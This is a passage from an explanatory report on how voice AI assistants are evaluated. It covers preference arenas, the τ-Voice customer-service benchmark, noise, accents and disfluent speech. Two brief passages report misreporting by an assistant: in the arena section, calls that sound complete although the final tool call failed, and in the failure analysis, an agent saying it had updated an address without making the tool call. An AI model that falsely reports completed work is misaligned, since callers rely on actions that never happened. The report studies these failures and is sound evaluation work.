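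The preference scores are also uncertain. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave most models a 95% interval of just under 30 points either way. Some scores have since moved much further. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus rose from 699 (±40) in September to 844 in December. Gaps of 20 or 30 points therefore mean little, but a gap of 234 is hard to attribute to errors in the scores.

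### Why task success does not settle the vote

More than half of the scenarios involve no action, so the preference scores partly reflect calls that the task success rate leaves out. This partly explains why people's favourite model is one that fails a quarter of its tasks.

The participants also have no way to check a booking. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) notes that some calls sound as though the assistant has completed the task when its final tool call failed. Paid participants never discover the failure, as a real patient would on arriving for the appointment. The arena therefore measures how people feel at the end of a call, which is only part of how they would feel about an assistant after a month.

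When the firm reviewed conversations, it found that the preferred models tended to answer quickly, sound natural and produce fewer odd noises, and that preference generally rose as delay fell. In the December table, the correlation between delay and preference is weak, at −0.12. It strengthens to −0.42 without Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its high setting, which is slow but popular. However, Artificial Analysis measures delay on the Big Bench Audio questions. A model may take much longer to respond to a logic puzzle than to a question about the price of a yoga class, so the published delay is a poor guide to how long the arena's participants waited.

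Gemini 4 Live has the shortest delay of the 25 models and beats Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on minimal at both reasoning and task success, yet the preference scores imply that people would choose the older model about 68% of the time. Gemini 4 Live's rating could still change a good deal, because the model only came out in December and the firm publishes a score once a model has 100 appearances and an interval no wider than 75 points either way.

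The three cascaded systems among the 21 entries on the September leaderboard came fifth, twelfth and nineteenth, so whether a system is cascaded doesn't determine its rank.

### The same model with more reasoning

Different models vary in voice, speed and training, so comparing one model at two levels of reasoning is a cleaner test. The December table has four such pairs, shown here from less reasoning to more.

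| Model | Reasoning | Preference | Task success | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3% → 96.6% | 1078 → 1063 | 74.1% → 73.1% | 0.96 → 2.99 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% → 97.7% | 1063 → 927 | 94.6% → 86.0% | 1.18 → 1.35 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8% → 96.6% | 928 → 943 | 88.2% → 89.8% | 1.12 → 1.14 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 86.8% → 95.8% | 956 → 954 | 87.6% → 91.2% | 0.97 → 1.21 s |

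In three of the four pairs, preference changed by 15 points or less, which is well within the error. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-2 each solved about 25 more puzzles per hundred, with no clear change in callers' preference. A longer delay could have cancelled out the benefit of better reasoning for Gemini, but it doesn't explain why GPT-Realtime-2, which was hardly any slower, also gained almost nothing. The simpler explanation for both results is that booking a dental check-up requires little formal logic.

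Gemini 3.8 Live is the exception. Its preference score fell by 136 points with extended thinking, which implies that people would choose the version without it about 69% of the time. Its task success with human callers also fell, although its score on τ-Voice, a benchmark with simulated callers, more than doubled. The measured delay rose by only 0.17 seconds. The published figures don't show why preference and task success fell.

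Successive versions of a model can also differ much more in preference than in reasoning. In mid-November Artificial Analysis still listed three generations of Grok Voice, with reasoning scores of 97.1%, 97.2% and 98.5% and preference scores of 903, 991 and 1059. The reasoning scores were nearly identical, yet people would pick the third generation over the first about 71% of the time. Task success rose from 80.7% to 94.6% between the first two, and scores for handling pauses and interruptions rose from 77.8% to 95.1%, so callers had real improvements to notice.

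OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scores higher on accuracy than the older GPT-Realtime-1.5 but lower on preference. On reasoning, the newer model scores 96.6% on its high setting, compared with 81.4% for the older one. On Audio MultiChallenge, a test of longer spoken conversations, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports 48.45% for the newer model at its highest reasoning setting and 34.73% for the older one. The arena's participants preferred the older model, which scored 1000 to the newer model's 943.

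### Voice Showdown: votes in people's own conversations

Participants in the Speech Agent Arena act out tasks that aren't their own, whereas Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, has collected votes from people who were asking about whatever they liked. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes blind comparisons inside ChatLab, a chat app that offers models from several companies. The app sends fewer than 5% of spoken prompts to a second model as well, and the user picks the better answer or calls a tie. According to VentureBeat, the app then switches the user to the winning model, which gives people a reason to vote honestly.

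The prompts cover more than 60 languages, though 65% of the comparisons are in English. Chitchat makes up 40% of the prompts and open questions another 33%. The median prompt lasts 11 seconds, and over half of the comparisons come after the first turn of a conversation. These conversations are much closer to ordinary use than scripted prompts are, but the users are not a cross-section of the public. When Voice Showdown launched in March 2026, they came from Scale's own community of data annotators.

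Gosai and colleagues controlled for influences unrelated to the quality of an answer. Both answers start at the same moment, so a faster model has no advantage. Both voices are the same gender, and neither is the voice the user has been hearing, because that would reveal which model was answering. A second set of ratings also adjusts for length and formatting. These controls make the comparison fairer, but the ratings leave out speed, which matters to people using an assistant at home.

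The models answer in text in one mode and in speech in the other. These are their speech ratings on 18 March 2026, next to their spoken-output scores on Audio MultiChallenge, which come from Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge*.

| Model | Preference | Adjusted for style | Audio MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1075 | 21.5% with thinking, 13.9% without |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1102 | 23.2% |
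| Grok Voice | 1024 | 1093 | not listed |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 1000 | 24.3% |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1015 | 20.4% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 | 34.7% |

The model with the highest benchmark score ranked last in user preference. Across the five models with both a benchmark score and a preference ranking, the rank correlation is −0.4 if Gemini's score with thinking is the right one to use, and −0.7 if its other score is. But apart from GPT Realtime 1.5's, most of the benchmark scores are too close together to rank with any confidence.

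The accuracy and preference rankings are similar when models answer in text. Six models have both a text-output score on Audio MultiChallenge and a preference score for text answers, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.84. Six models are too few to prove much, and they differ widely in ability, from Gemini 3 Pro to Microsoft's small Phi-4 Multimodal, which makes a high correlation more likely. But the similarity disappears for spoken answers on the same benchmark and in the same app.

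The votes are not arbitrary, since GPT-4o Audio, Qwen 3 Omni and Voxtral Small finished in the same order in Voice Showdown's text mode as in HUMANS, even though the people and the way of asking were different.

Voice Showdown's users preferred longer answers even when the models spoke, whereas many HUMANS participants complained that answers were too long. This is probably because ChatLab shows a transcript beside the audio and accepts a vote after three seconds of listening to each answer, so users can skim a long answer without listening to all of it.

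### Why GPT Realtime 1.5 came last

OpenAI presented GPT Realtime 1.5 as an improvement in most respects. Its announcement, *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*, listed gains in reasoning, transcription of letters and digits, instruction following, and reliability across several languages.

Voice Showdown's users mostly complained that the models misunderstood them. After a spoken comparison, they could mark up to three faults in the losing answer: the model misheard, the content was insufficient, or the voice sounded worse. For GPT Realtime 1.5, mishearing accounted for 51% of the failures. One user mentioned an interview with a firm called Quest Management and got information about risk management. Another spoke a Nigerian language, and the model took it for incoherent speech and recommended mental health support.

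The model also replied in English to about 20% of prompts in other languages, compared with about 10% for GPT Realtime and 7% for GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio. These mismatches were frequent in Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Turkish, all of which the models support, so rare languages were not the main cause. Mismatches were most common on prompts shorter than about eight seconds, which contain little speech to identify the language from.

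Mishearing explains only some of these language mismatches. Gosai and colleagues found far fewer when the same models answered in text, even though the models received the same kind of audio. So at least some of the time, the model had enough information to choose the right language and went wrong while producing speech. Someone who asks a question in Hindi and hears an answer in English will probably mark it as mishearing, whichever step failed.

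GPT Realtime 1.5 is rated 920 and its predecessor 962, which implies that the newer model would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. That is a modest decline, but the text of the Voice Showdown report mentions a much higher loss rate of three in four. When the newer model understood a request, the content of its responses failed less often than its predecessor's.

In the Speech Agent Arena, the same two models rank in the opposite order. GPT-Realtime-1.5 led GPT Realtime by 56 points in September and by 32 in December. The two results are compatible if the newer model is better at handling a call in English and worse at recognizing a short remark in Turkish. The arena's published scenarios are all in English, and each call lasts long enough for the participant to repeat a name. A team choosing between the two models would need to know who its callers will be, including which languages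 they speak.

### Short prompts, long conversations and noisy rooms

Across all the speech models in Voice Showdown, the most common reason for losing depended on how long the user had spoken. It was mishearing for prompts under 10 seconds (38% of failures) and insufficient content for prompts over 40 seconds (31%). A short prompt gives the model little context for guessing an unclear word, while a long one usually makes the topic clear but needs a fuller answer.

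Longer conversations had a similar effect, with content accounting for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn on. Gosai and colleagues also report that most models won less often as conversations went on, while the GPT Realtime models improved slightly. Win rates cannot establish that assistants in general get worse over a conversation, because every loss for one model is a win for another. The shift toward content failures is better evidence, and a benchmark of single questions would miss it.

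Models also failed to understand users about 12% more often in the quarter of recordings with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, where speech was weakest relative to background sound. The increase for GPT Realtime 1.5 was roughly twice the average. The recordings come from people's real surroundings, so the noisy ones may also differ in other ways, such as the microphone or the speaker's distance from it.

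The choice of voice made a large difference. In the launch post, also titled *Voice Showdown*, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) report that one unnamed model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst. Against an opponent of average rating, the top model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio, would win about 58% of the time and the bottom model, GPT Realtime 1.5, about 38%, a gap of 20 points. Chance probably exaggerates the 30-point gap, because each voice received fewer votes than a whole model. Even so, an accuracy benchmark that grades only the words of an answer would give both voices the same score.

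### Mishearing in Voice Showdown and in HUMANS

Mishearing is a leading reason for losing in Voice Showdown but was a minor complaint in HUMANS, at 8.7%. The most important difference is that HUMANS included only native English speakers in the United States. More than a third of Voice Showdown's comparisons were in other languages, and its English speakers came from all over the world, with varied accents and background noise.

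The two studies also counted complaints differently. HUMANS participants gave open-ended feedback, while Voice Showdown's users picked from three faults. Slowness was not one of the three, and it could not have been, because both answers started at the same time. With fewer possible complaints, each one gets a larger share. Some complaints that HUMANS classed as misunderstood intent would probably have counted as mishearing in Voice Showdown.

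Mishearing a sentence also hurts an assistant more in Voice Showdown than in HUMANS. A HUMANS participant had ten minutes, so they could repeat the sentence and still have a good conversation. Voice Showdown compares two answers to one prompt, so the model that misheard loses. And HUMANS did not include GPT Realtime 1.5, which had by far the most trouble understanding people.

The low figure in HUMANS is believable for the people it covers. Gan and colleagues recommend their benchmark only for products aimed at English speakers, and write that other languages would need different tasks and newly fitted weights.

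## How much do speech, noise and accents lower task success?

Votes show that people dislike being misheard, but measuring how many tasks fail as a result requires setting the same tasks in text, clear speech and bad audio. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) did this in *τ-Voice* with 278 customer-service tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. Three voice systems completed between 31% and 51% in clean audio, and between 26% and 38% when callers had accents, spoke over background noise and often interrupted.

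Newer voice systems do much better, and a good part of the original gap probably had little to do with sound.

### What happens to a voice on its way to the assistant

A phone on a kitchen table picks up everything in the room, so what matters is how strong the speech is compared with the rest. Engineers express this as the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech ÷ power of the background sound)

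At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the background are equally powerful. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the background, and at 20 dB a hundred times. Below 0 dB the background is more powerful than the speech.

The speech-to-noise ratio falls quickly with distance. In open space, each doubling of the distance between mouth and microphone cuts the power of the arriving speech to a quarter, a loss of about 6 dB. Someone who gets 20 dB with the phone 25 cm away would get only about 2 dB at two metres, if the dishwasher noise reaching the phone stays the same. Indoors the loss is smaller because walls reflect some of the speech back, but the reflections arrive slightly late and smear each sound into the next, an effect called reverberation.

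The microphone can also pick up the assistant's own voice from the loudspeaker. Phones can subtract most of this echo because they have a copy of what they just played. If some echo remains, a full-duplex assistant may treat it as an interruption.

A competing voice usually does more harm than a dishwasher at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Software can filter out much of the dishwasher's steady hum because it is quite different from speech, but a television presenter speaks real words, which a recogniser may add to the request. The ratio does not reflect this difference because it measures only power.

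Phone lines degrade speech further. G.711, a long-established standard for phone audio, samples sound 8,000 times per second, so it cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" is above that limit, which is why people on the phone say "F as in Freddie". Internet calls also travel in small packets, and those that never arrive leave gaps in the audio. Ray and colleagues simulated gaps of 150 milliseconds, long enough to remove a consonant.

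### Why one misheard name can block a whole task

Names are hard to guess from context, and the letters of an email address are harder still. Suppose a recogniser gets each character right 98% of the time, with independent errors. It then gets a whole 20-character address right with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so a third of the addresses contain at least one mistake, even though 98% looks like an excellent score.

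A customer-service agent usually has to identify the caller before changing anything. Sierra, which developed τ-Voice and sells AI customer-service agents, describes this step as the bottleneck. If the agent gets the name or email wrong, it can't find the account, so it can't process a refund, an exchange or a change of address.

Ray and colleagues instructed every system to ask the caller to spell the name, and to ask again if the lookup failed, but the systems still got names and emails wrong after callers had spelled them letter by letter. Spoken letters such as "B", "D", "P" and "T" are hard to recognize because they are short, sound alike and come with no context.

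Identifying a customer can take a lot of work even when it succeeds. In one sample call, a simulated customer called Mei Patel wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and check her address. Google's system first looks up an email address she never gave and finds no account. It then asks for her email, or her name and zip code. She doesn't remember her email, so she starts spelling her name, but the system begins talking after the first letter of her surname. She finishes the surname and gives the zip code, and the system finds the right account about a minute into the call.

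A newer test, τ-Entity, covers only this problem. As Artificial Analysis describes it, the voice system phones a simulated customer of a clinic, a garage or a hotel to collect one missing value, such as a phone number or the name of a medication. The system decides whether to ask for a spelling or read the value back. Each of the 200 tasks runs once in ordinary audio, once with heavy line noise and once with heavy distortion of the speech, and counts only if the value is right all three times. This rule is strict, since a system with a 90% chance of success on each run would score about 73% if its errors were independent. But it suits the problem, because a clinic cannot use a medication name that is only nearly right.

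### How τ-Voice works

The 278 tasks come from an existing text benchmark and cover retail (114), airlines (50) and telecoms (114). The tested system plays the service agent and has tools for looking up and changing records. It gets credit for a task only if the final database matches the correct one and it has told the caller everything the task required.

GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's lines, a synthetic voice speaks them, and software adds the effects of a room and a phone line. The caller and the assistant exchange audio in 200-millisecond slices, so they can talk at the same time. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt.

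In the clean condition, callers have American accents, speak without background noise and never interrupt. The realistic condition adds five other voices, background chatter or traffic, lost packets, coughs, remarks to other people in the room, and interruptions. Both conditions use phone compression, so even the clean audio is no better than an ordinary phone call.

Ray and colleagues used fairly mild steady background noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 dB, which means the speech had about 32 times the power of the noise. Short bursts, such as a dog's bark, came only about once a minute, at ratios from 10 dB down to −5 dB. At −5 dB, the noise is about three times as powerful as the speech.

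| System | Text | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | – | 31% | 26% |

For all three voice systems, task success dropped more between GPT-5 in text and the voice system in clean speech than between clean and realistic speech. xAI's system scored 34 points below GPT-5 in clean speech and lost about 12 more in realistic speech. OpenAI's scored 36 points below and lost another 14, and Google's scored 54 points below and lost another 5.

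The first step involves a change of model as well as the switch to speech. GPT-5 could reason silently for as long as it needed, while the voice systems had to keep a live conversation going. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, is arguably the fairer comparison. xAI's system finished 3 points behind GPT-4.1 in clean audio and 16 points behind in realistic audio, so most of the gap in realistic conditions came from the worse audio.

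The pattern also differs between kinds of task. In retail, OpenAI's voice system completed 71% of tasks in clean audio and 45% in realistic audio, while GPT-5 completed 81% in text. Noise, accents and interruptions therefore lowered task success far more than the move from text to clean speech did. In telecoms, xAI's voice system completed 58% of tasks in clean audio, while GPT-4.1 completed 34% in text. A voice system can beat a text system if its underlying model is better at the task. Ray and colleagues did not test any single model in both text and speech, so their figures don't show how much of the difference between text and clean audio is due to speech.

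### Accents, interruptions and noise, one at a time

Ray and colleagues added one factor at a time to the retail tasks in clean audio to see which part of the "realistic" condition lowered task success.

| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise and line faults added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
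| Interruptions and other turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All of them | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered task success by 10 points on average, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4, but no system's losses matched those proportions. Accents lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by just 1. Turn-taking lowered OpenAI's score by 14 points and Google's by 11, but raised xAI's by 4.

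That gain is probably due to chance. With 114 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 5 points. Chance may also explain why xAI did better with everything added (39%) than with accents alone (30%), since background noise is unlikely to help. The larger drops are less likely to be due to chance. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice in each condition, and for every provider the drops from text to clean speech and from clean to realistic speech were both statistically significant.

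OpenAI's loss from turn-taking fits its system's behavior across all the realistic calls, where it ignored only 6% of the sounds that needed no reaction, such as coughs, "mm-hmm" and words spoken to someone else. A caller who cleared their throat could therefore stop it mid-sentence.

The accent result needs more caution. The five extra voices, all synthetic, were an elderly American woman and speakers with Bengali, Sichuan, French and Maharashtrian accents. The voice instructions also called for one speaker to sound hurried, another distracted, and the Bengali speaker far away. The "accents" condition therefore also changes pace and apparent distance, and a synthetic Bengali accent may not contain the features that cause trouble in a real one. Ray and colleagues call their accent findings indicative. Still, with the same voices, one of Google's and xAI's systems lost almost nothing while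 the other lost more than a third of its successes, so an average over several providers would be of little use to a company whose customers have accents like these.

The small effect of noise is just as easy to overinterpret. It applies to speech about 15 dB louder than the background noise, and that margin could easily be 10 dB smaller when someone speaks across a kitchen.

### What went wrong in the failed calls

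Two raters labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. Of these calls, 43 came from tasks that two text models had completed but most of the voice systems had failed in clean audio. The other 48 came from tasks that most of the voice systems had completed in clean audio but failed in realistic audio.

| First critical error | Failed in clean audio | Failed only in realistic audio |
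|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | 13 | 16 |
| Agent's transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent ran out of time or went silent | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller's mistake | 9 | 5 |

Transcription errors started 23% of the failures in the first group and 33% in the second. Many of the other failures would have happened even with a perfect transcript. In one call, the agent said it had updated the shipping address but had made no tool call. In others, it completed one part of a request but not the rest.

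Noise shouldn't affect logic, yet reasoning errors are common among tasks that failed only in realistic audio. Some of these failures may be due to chance. A system that completes a task on half of its attempts will sometimes pass in clean audio and fail in realistic audio, even if the noise made no difference. A long exchange over a name may also leave the system with more to keep track of. The raters saw systems go silent after several failed identifications and wordy ones run out of time.

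The simulated caller caused 21% of the failures in the first group and 10% in the second, so the scores somewhat understate what the systems could do. But the caller was also easier to serve than a real customer, because it had a perfect memory and more patience than most people. The agent's tools also responded instantly. Ray and colleagues didn't measure satisfaction or the sound of the agent's voice. A call that ended with the correct refund after three rounds of spelling counted as a full success, although a real customer might have hung up after the second round.

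### From 38% to almost 80%

Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score for a voice system on these tasks rose from 30% for OpenAI's August 2025 model to 67% for an xAI model from April 2026. The largest single rise, 29 points in about two months, came when xAI added reasoning to its voice model. That rise started from the 38% scored with realistic audio, so the 67% was also measured on difficult calls.

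Artificial Analysis ran the same xAI model and got 52.1%. Different caller voices may be one reason for the gap. Sierra keeps its official voices private so that developers cannot tune their systems to them, and Artificial Analysis built its own from published descriptions. The two sets of results are much closer for GPT-Realtime-1.5, at 35% and 38.8%.

By mid-November 2026, a model from the voice company Phonic led Artificial Analysis' table with 79.9%, followed by GPT-Live-1 at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. Text models had reached about 85% by April, according to Sierra, so the leading voice systems were approaching that level.

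Much of the improvement seems to come from better reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Live completed 30.1% of the tasks normally and 68.6% with extended thinking. GPT-Live-1 went from 59.3% to 74.5% with a stronger background text model working at a higher setting, though both figures come from single trials. Extra thinking could hardly have helped this much if misheard names had caused nearly all the failures. It may also have helped with names, since a system that reasons can detect a failed lookup and try another spelling. GPT-Realtime-2 gained less from extra reasoning, rising only from 30.8% to 39.8% between its lowest and highest settings.

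All of these scores appear to come from the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis has since adopted τ-Voice 2.0, which differs in several ways.

| | τ-Voice 1.0 | τ-Voice 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 278, mostly retail and telecoms | 150, with 50 in each field |
| Model writing the caller's lines | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
| Caller voices | Seven, with varied accents | Two |
| Calls in which the caller contradicts its instructions | Included in the published results | Discarded and run again, up to three times |

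Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. The last change alone should raise scores, because caller errors caused many of the failures. The new version probably gives less information about accents, because it uses two voices instead of seven.

The labels have caused some confusion. On 23 November, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, had a chart labelled τ-Voice 2.0 above a table with the same figures as a week earlier. The firm's Japanese account of its methods, *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, dates the switch in its overall index to December, so it would be a mistake to read 79.9% as a result on the new test.

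### The same systems with human callers

A high τ-Voice score is weak evidence that people will like a system. Across the 22 configurations in the November table with both a τ-Voice score and a preference score, the correlation between the two is 0.23, with a 95% interval at least as wide as −0.21 to 0.59. Callers most preferred Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting, which completed only 26.2% of the τ-Voice tasks.

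The correlation with task success is a little higher, at 0.37, in the Speech Agent Arena, where the callers are human. But the success rates on the two benchmarks are very different. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 38.8% of the τ-Voice tasks and 85.1% of the arena's.

The arena's tasks are simpler, such as ordering two pizzas for less than $45, and its marking is more forgiving about names. If a caller doesn't spell a name, the judge accepts a different spelling as long as it is clear who is meant and the tool accepts it. This is reasonable for pizza, since an order for "Hannah" will still reach Anna, but a search for Anna's account under "Hannah" finds nothing. The effect of a misheard name therefore depends on what the assistant has to do with it, and the same speech recognition will look much worse on a benchmark full of account lookups than on one full of pizza orders.

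### Single questions lose much less

Each spoken instruction in VoiceBench stands alone. Chen and colleagues varied the instructions by speaker (e.g. accent), environment (e.g. reverberation) and content (e.g. mispronounced words).

On these items, giving a model sound instead of a transcript now makes little difference. The current leaderboard has no scores for typed versions of the questions, so the nearest comparison is between cascades and models that take in sound directly. GPT-4o scores 87.8 out of 100 with transcripts from the recogniser Whisper, and GPT-4o-Audio scores 86.8. The small text model Llama 3.1 8B scores 77.5 with Whisper's transcripts and 74.9 as part of Ultravox, which feeds it sound. The highest score, 89.4, belongs to an NVIDIA model that takes in sound directly. These comparisons don't show errors that both designs make, such as failures on a recording too poor for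 either to use.

The choice of recogniser can still matter for some types of question. Replacing Whisper's large model with its faster "turbo" version in the cascade with Llama 3.1 8B lowers the score on SD-QA, a set of factual questions recorded by people, from 70.4 to 58.2. The same change lowers the score on a set of multiple-choice science questions in synthetic speech only from 72.5 to 72.1. One plausible reason is that factual questions often depend on a single name, whereas a list of possible answers helps a model work out a garbled word.

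GPT-4o's results show how VoiceBench scores alone could lead a developer to think speech was almost a solved problem. Its audio version scores within about a point of the cascade on VoiceBench, yet a close relative, GPT-4o Realtime, completed only 27.9% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' runs of τ-Voice. A VoiceBench item needs one good answer to one request, while a τ-Voice task requires the model to get the name, order and policy right and then take the correct action, all in the same call.

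### Real recordings and real accents

Simulated audio lets researchers change one factor at a time, but people in noisy places also raise their voices, move closer to the phone or give up. Recordings from real surroundings include these behaviors. The 12% rise in misunderstandings in Voice Showdown's noisiest recordings is consistent with the small effect of noise in τ-Voice, although Voice Showdown measured complaints about single answers and τ-Voice measured completed tasks.

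There is much less evidence on accents. τ-Voice used synthetic accents, HUMANS included only native speakers in the United States, and Voice Showdown's published results do not separate the effect of accents from that of microphones, rooms or requests. Little is still known about how many tasks a current assistant fails because of a real Bengali or Nigerian accent, but xAI's 18-point drop is a reason to measure this.

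Tests that overstate accuracy were a problem before language-model assistants existed. In 2020, *WER we are and WER we think we are* questioned the very low word error rates developers reported on standard benchmarks. Szymański and colleagues ran three commercial recognisers on recordings of real, spontaneous conversations and found error rates well above the best published results.

Speech recognition has improved since then, so the 2020 figures don't show how well current products perform. Many voice systems now produce no separate transcript from which to calculate a word error rate, so researchers increasingly measure task success instead. But measuring task success does not make the test speech more realistic. For example, τ-Voice's callers say "um" because they are instructed to, and they never forget why they called.

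## What do hesitations and self-corrections do to the answer?

Callers sometimes forget why they called or change their minds halfway through a sentence. Strong voice models now handle "um" and "uh" well, at least when they receive the whole recording. They have much more trouble when speakers correct themselves or when a stutter breaks up the sounds inside a word.

### The three parts of a self-correction

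Linguists divide a self-correction such as "set an alarm for seven, uh no, seven thirty" into three parts: the reparandum is the words the speaker withdraws (the first "seven"), the interregnum is the signal that a repair is coming ("uh no"), and the repair is the replacement ("seven thirty"). Speakers often leave out the signal, and then the listener must work out from the two times alone that the second replaces the first.

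Most other disfluencies are simpler than corrections. Fillers and silent pauses add nothing to the request, and a repetition ("set set an alarm") only duplicates words. Software can delete fillers and repeated words without understanding the sentence. In a restart, also called a false start, the speaker abandons one request for another, as in "how long does, no, set an alarm for seven thirty". To handle a restart or a correction, software has to identify which parts of the sentence the speaker still means.

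An assistant may get the alarm wrong by setting one for each time, or by setting it for seven while the speaker is still talking and never changing it. The correction may also get lost before it reaches the language model. Siegel of Scale AI notes that transcripts often arrive with interruptions to the flow of speech removed. If the clean-up removes "uh no" but leaves both times, the model receives "set an alarm for seven seven thirty" and has to guess which time the speaker meant.

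Deleting the withdrawn words isn't always safe either. In "call Anna's clinic, no, call her at home", the speaker names Anna only in the withdrawn words.

### How much accuracy earlier text models lost

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a large scale in *DISFL-QA*, before today's voice models existed. They took 11,825 questions from SQuAD, a standard set of written questions about Wikipedia passages, and had linguists add a disfluency to each without changing its meaning. A question about where Normandy is became "In what country is Norse found no wait Normandy". More than 90% of the additions were corrections or restarts. The researchers told the linguists to leave out fillers because software could already detect those fairly easily.

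T5, a leading language model of the time, answered "France" to the original question and "Denmark" to the disfluent one. Over the whole test, its F1 score fell from 89.6 to 61.6.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from questions that T5 stopped answering. Some SQuAD questions can't be answered from the passage, and a model has to recognise them and decline to answer. T5 wrongly declined 71 answerable questions in their fluent form and 1,091 in their disfluent form, while its wrong answers rose only from 150 to 168. A version of T5 that had never learned to decline lost 13 points on the answerable questions, compared with 56 for the version that had.

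Training on disfluent questions recovered most of the loss.

| Approach | F1 on disfluent questions |
|---|---|
| No preparation | 61.6 |
| Existing clean-up program, trained on phone conversations | 65.7 |
| Training on disfluencies made by simple rules | 82.3 |
| Training on 7,182 questions altered by people | 86.5 |
| Rewriting the question fluently, then answering it | 87.2 |
| For comparison: T5 on the fluent questions | 89.6 |

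The best approach recovered about 91% of the lost points. The existing clean-up program helped little, probably because most of the disfluencies in its training conversations were plain repetitions. It also only deleted words, so it could not have repaired the request about Anna.

The linguists typed their questions, had time to think, and deliberately took misleading words from the passage, so Disfl-QA's corrections are probably more confusing than most that people make aloud. T5 is also far weaker than today's models. The 28-point loss shows that a model that does very well on fluent questions can do much worse on disfluent ones, but it doesn't show how much a current assistant would lose.

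### Fillers, repeated words and repeated sounds

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALBENCH-DF*, ran a similar experiment on 22 models that take in speech directly. They used 2,300 general-knowledge questions in synthetic speech and added each kind of disfluency to all of them. Their measure is the share of a model's accuracy that survives:

share kept = accuracy on disfluent questions ÷ accuracy on fluent questions

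| Disfluency | Average of 22 models | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Pauses | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Repetitions | 76% | 94% | 83% |
| Corrections | 74% | 95% | 99% |
| Restarts | 48% | 99% | 99% |

The results are good evidence that a strong model can ignore fillers such as "um". Even with at least three fillers in a short question, the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 93% of its accuracy. A developer who tests an assistant by adding "um" to the questions will therefore find few problems.

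Repetitions do more harm, but only when they break up words. On average, the 22 models kept 95% of their accuracy when whole words were repeated, 72% when the first sound of a word was repeated, and 65% when the repeated sound could be anywhere in the word. One small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, correctly named Nigeria as the African country with the most people, but answered South Africa when the question contained "A-african" and "cou-country".

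Speech recognition is the weak point when speech is disfluent. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts from Whisper and from Wav2Vec, an older recogniser that does worse on fluent speech. With severe sound repetition, GPT-4o kept 58% of its accuracy with Whisper's transcripts and 68% with Wav2Vec's. One plausible reason is that Wav2Vec outputs letters sound by sound, while Whisper tends to output likely words and so may turn a stuttered word into a different real one. GPT-4o mini kept only 48% with the same Whisper transcripts, which suggests that a better language model can make up for some recognition errors.

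### Changes of mind

On restarts, fourteen models kept less than 30% of their accuracy and the other eight kept at least 87%, so the average of 48% is misleading. Liu and colleagues suggest that the failing models focus on the false start and do not reconcile it with the final question.

Length is a likelier explanation. In this test, a "restart" is a long stretch of irrelevant talk followed by the question, lasting about 28 seconds in the mild condition and 45 seconds in the medium one. The table's figures come from the medium condition. VocalNet-qwen25-7B kept 99% of its accuracy in the mild condition and 22% in the medium one. It uses Whisper's encoder, which processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, so the question may never have reached the language model in the medium condition. When the question came before the irrelevant talk, the same model kept 97% of its accuracy.

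Self-corrections seem to be more of a test of understanding. The speaker asks one question, says something like "no, wait", and asks another. Models built on language models of up to 3 billion parameters kept 52% of their accuracy on average, those of 3 to 8 billion kept 81%, and larger open models kept 89%. But these corrections are easy, since the speaker asks the second question in full and a listener could ignore everything before it. A correction such as "seven thirty" is not a request on its own, so the assistant has to join it to the beginning of the sentence.

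*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested harder changes of mind with real voices. It has 452 conversations of three to eight turns each, recorded by 47 people. In the Voice Editing part, people correct themselves mid-sentence ("Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six") or revise something from an earlier turn, often several times, and then ask for the final version. The model receives the conversation up to that point and passes only if its answer meets every criterion on a list.

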